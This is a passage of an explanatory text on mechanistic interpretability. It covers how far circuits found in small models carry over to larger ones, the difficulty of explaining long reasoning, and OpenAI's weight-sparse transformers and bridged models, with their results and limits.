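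It is quite plausible that findings about a task like indirect object identification (IOI) carry over to larger models. But researchers chose these tasks because small models can do them. Nearly all the Pythia models ended up about equally good at all four tasks, so there was little pressure on the larger ones to develop a better method. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, would show different trends. For the behaviours that people worry about most, there may be no small model to extrapolate from, as was already the case when researchers studied how Chinchilla chooses the letter of the correct multiple-choice answer.

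A larger model may also use several mechanisms at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, works out the capital of the state containing Dallas partly in two steps and partly through a shortcut. Researchers who find a familiar circuit in a large model still need to check how much of the behaviour it accounts for and whether the model relies on another mechanism for harder prompts.

Long reasoning creates a different problem, because circuit searches usually explain a single output token, and a model that works through a problem in writing may produce thousands. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the computation runs partly through the text. An attribution graph for the final answer might show only that the model copied it from the previous line. To explain the whole process, researchers would need to explain many steps and how they depend on one another.

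A circuit found for one token may be a poor guide to how the model predicts the next. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a small model, similar in design to GPT-2, that had to recall a sequence from earlier in its input. Edge Pruning found accurate circuits for two consecutive predictions, and the circuits shared no edges. However, the search used only one arrangement of the input, and circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism.

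### Training models to be easier to explain

Researchers can train a model whose circuits are easier to find than those of an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

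The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team trained masks to find the smallest circuit that did the task well with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing them from the full network severely damaged performance.

One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer detects the opening mark and records whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where that type determines the output. The edges are individual weights, so this explanation is much more detailed than a list of heads.

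Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Longer text lowers the average, so the model should fail on long nested lists. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. Among 40 tokens, the average is only 0.05, and the model should treat the nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

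However, the team interpreted only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and chose them because they looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes.

The circuits also depend on a choice of task, but it may be possible to explain some weights without choosing a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models have roles that can be understood individually. The same method found far fewer of these weights in ordinary models. A weight can still contribute differently to different circuits, so explaining weights one by one may not explain how they work together.

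The main drawback of weight-sparse models is the amount of computation they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as for ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability. But the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and doubts that this approach will ever produce models that match the most capable ones.

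They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the two with "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before each attention and MLP layer. They also trained the output to stay close to normal when a run switched between the models partway through.

The team then changed features in the sparse model and translated the changes into the ordinary model. When they changed the feature for a double quotation mark to look like a single one, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single mark. Making a line that began with "return" look like one that began with "while" also made the ordinary model more likely to end the line with a colon, but the effect was smaller.

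These results are preliminary, since they come from two hand-picked features in models with only four layers. They also show that the ordinary model uses the translated information, but not that it computes that information the same way as the sparse model. To reduce the compute needed for large models, Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Even then, they expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and they acknowledge that some of what capable models do may have no simple description.
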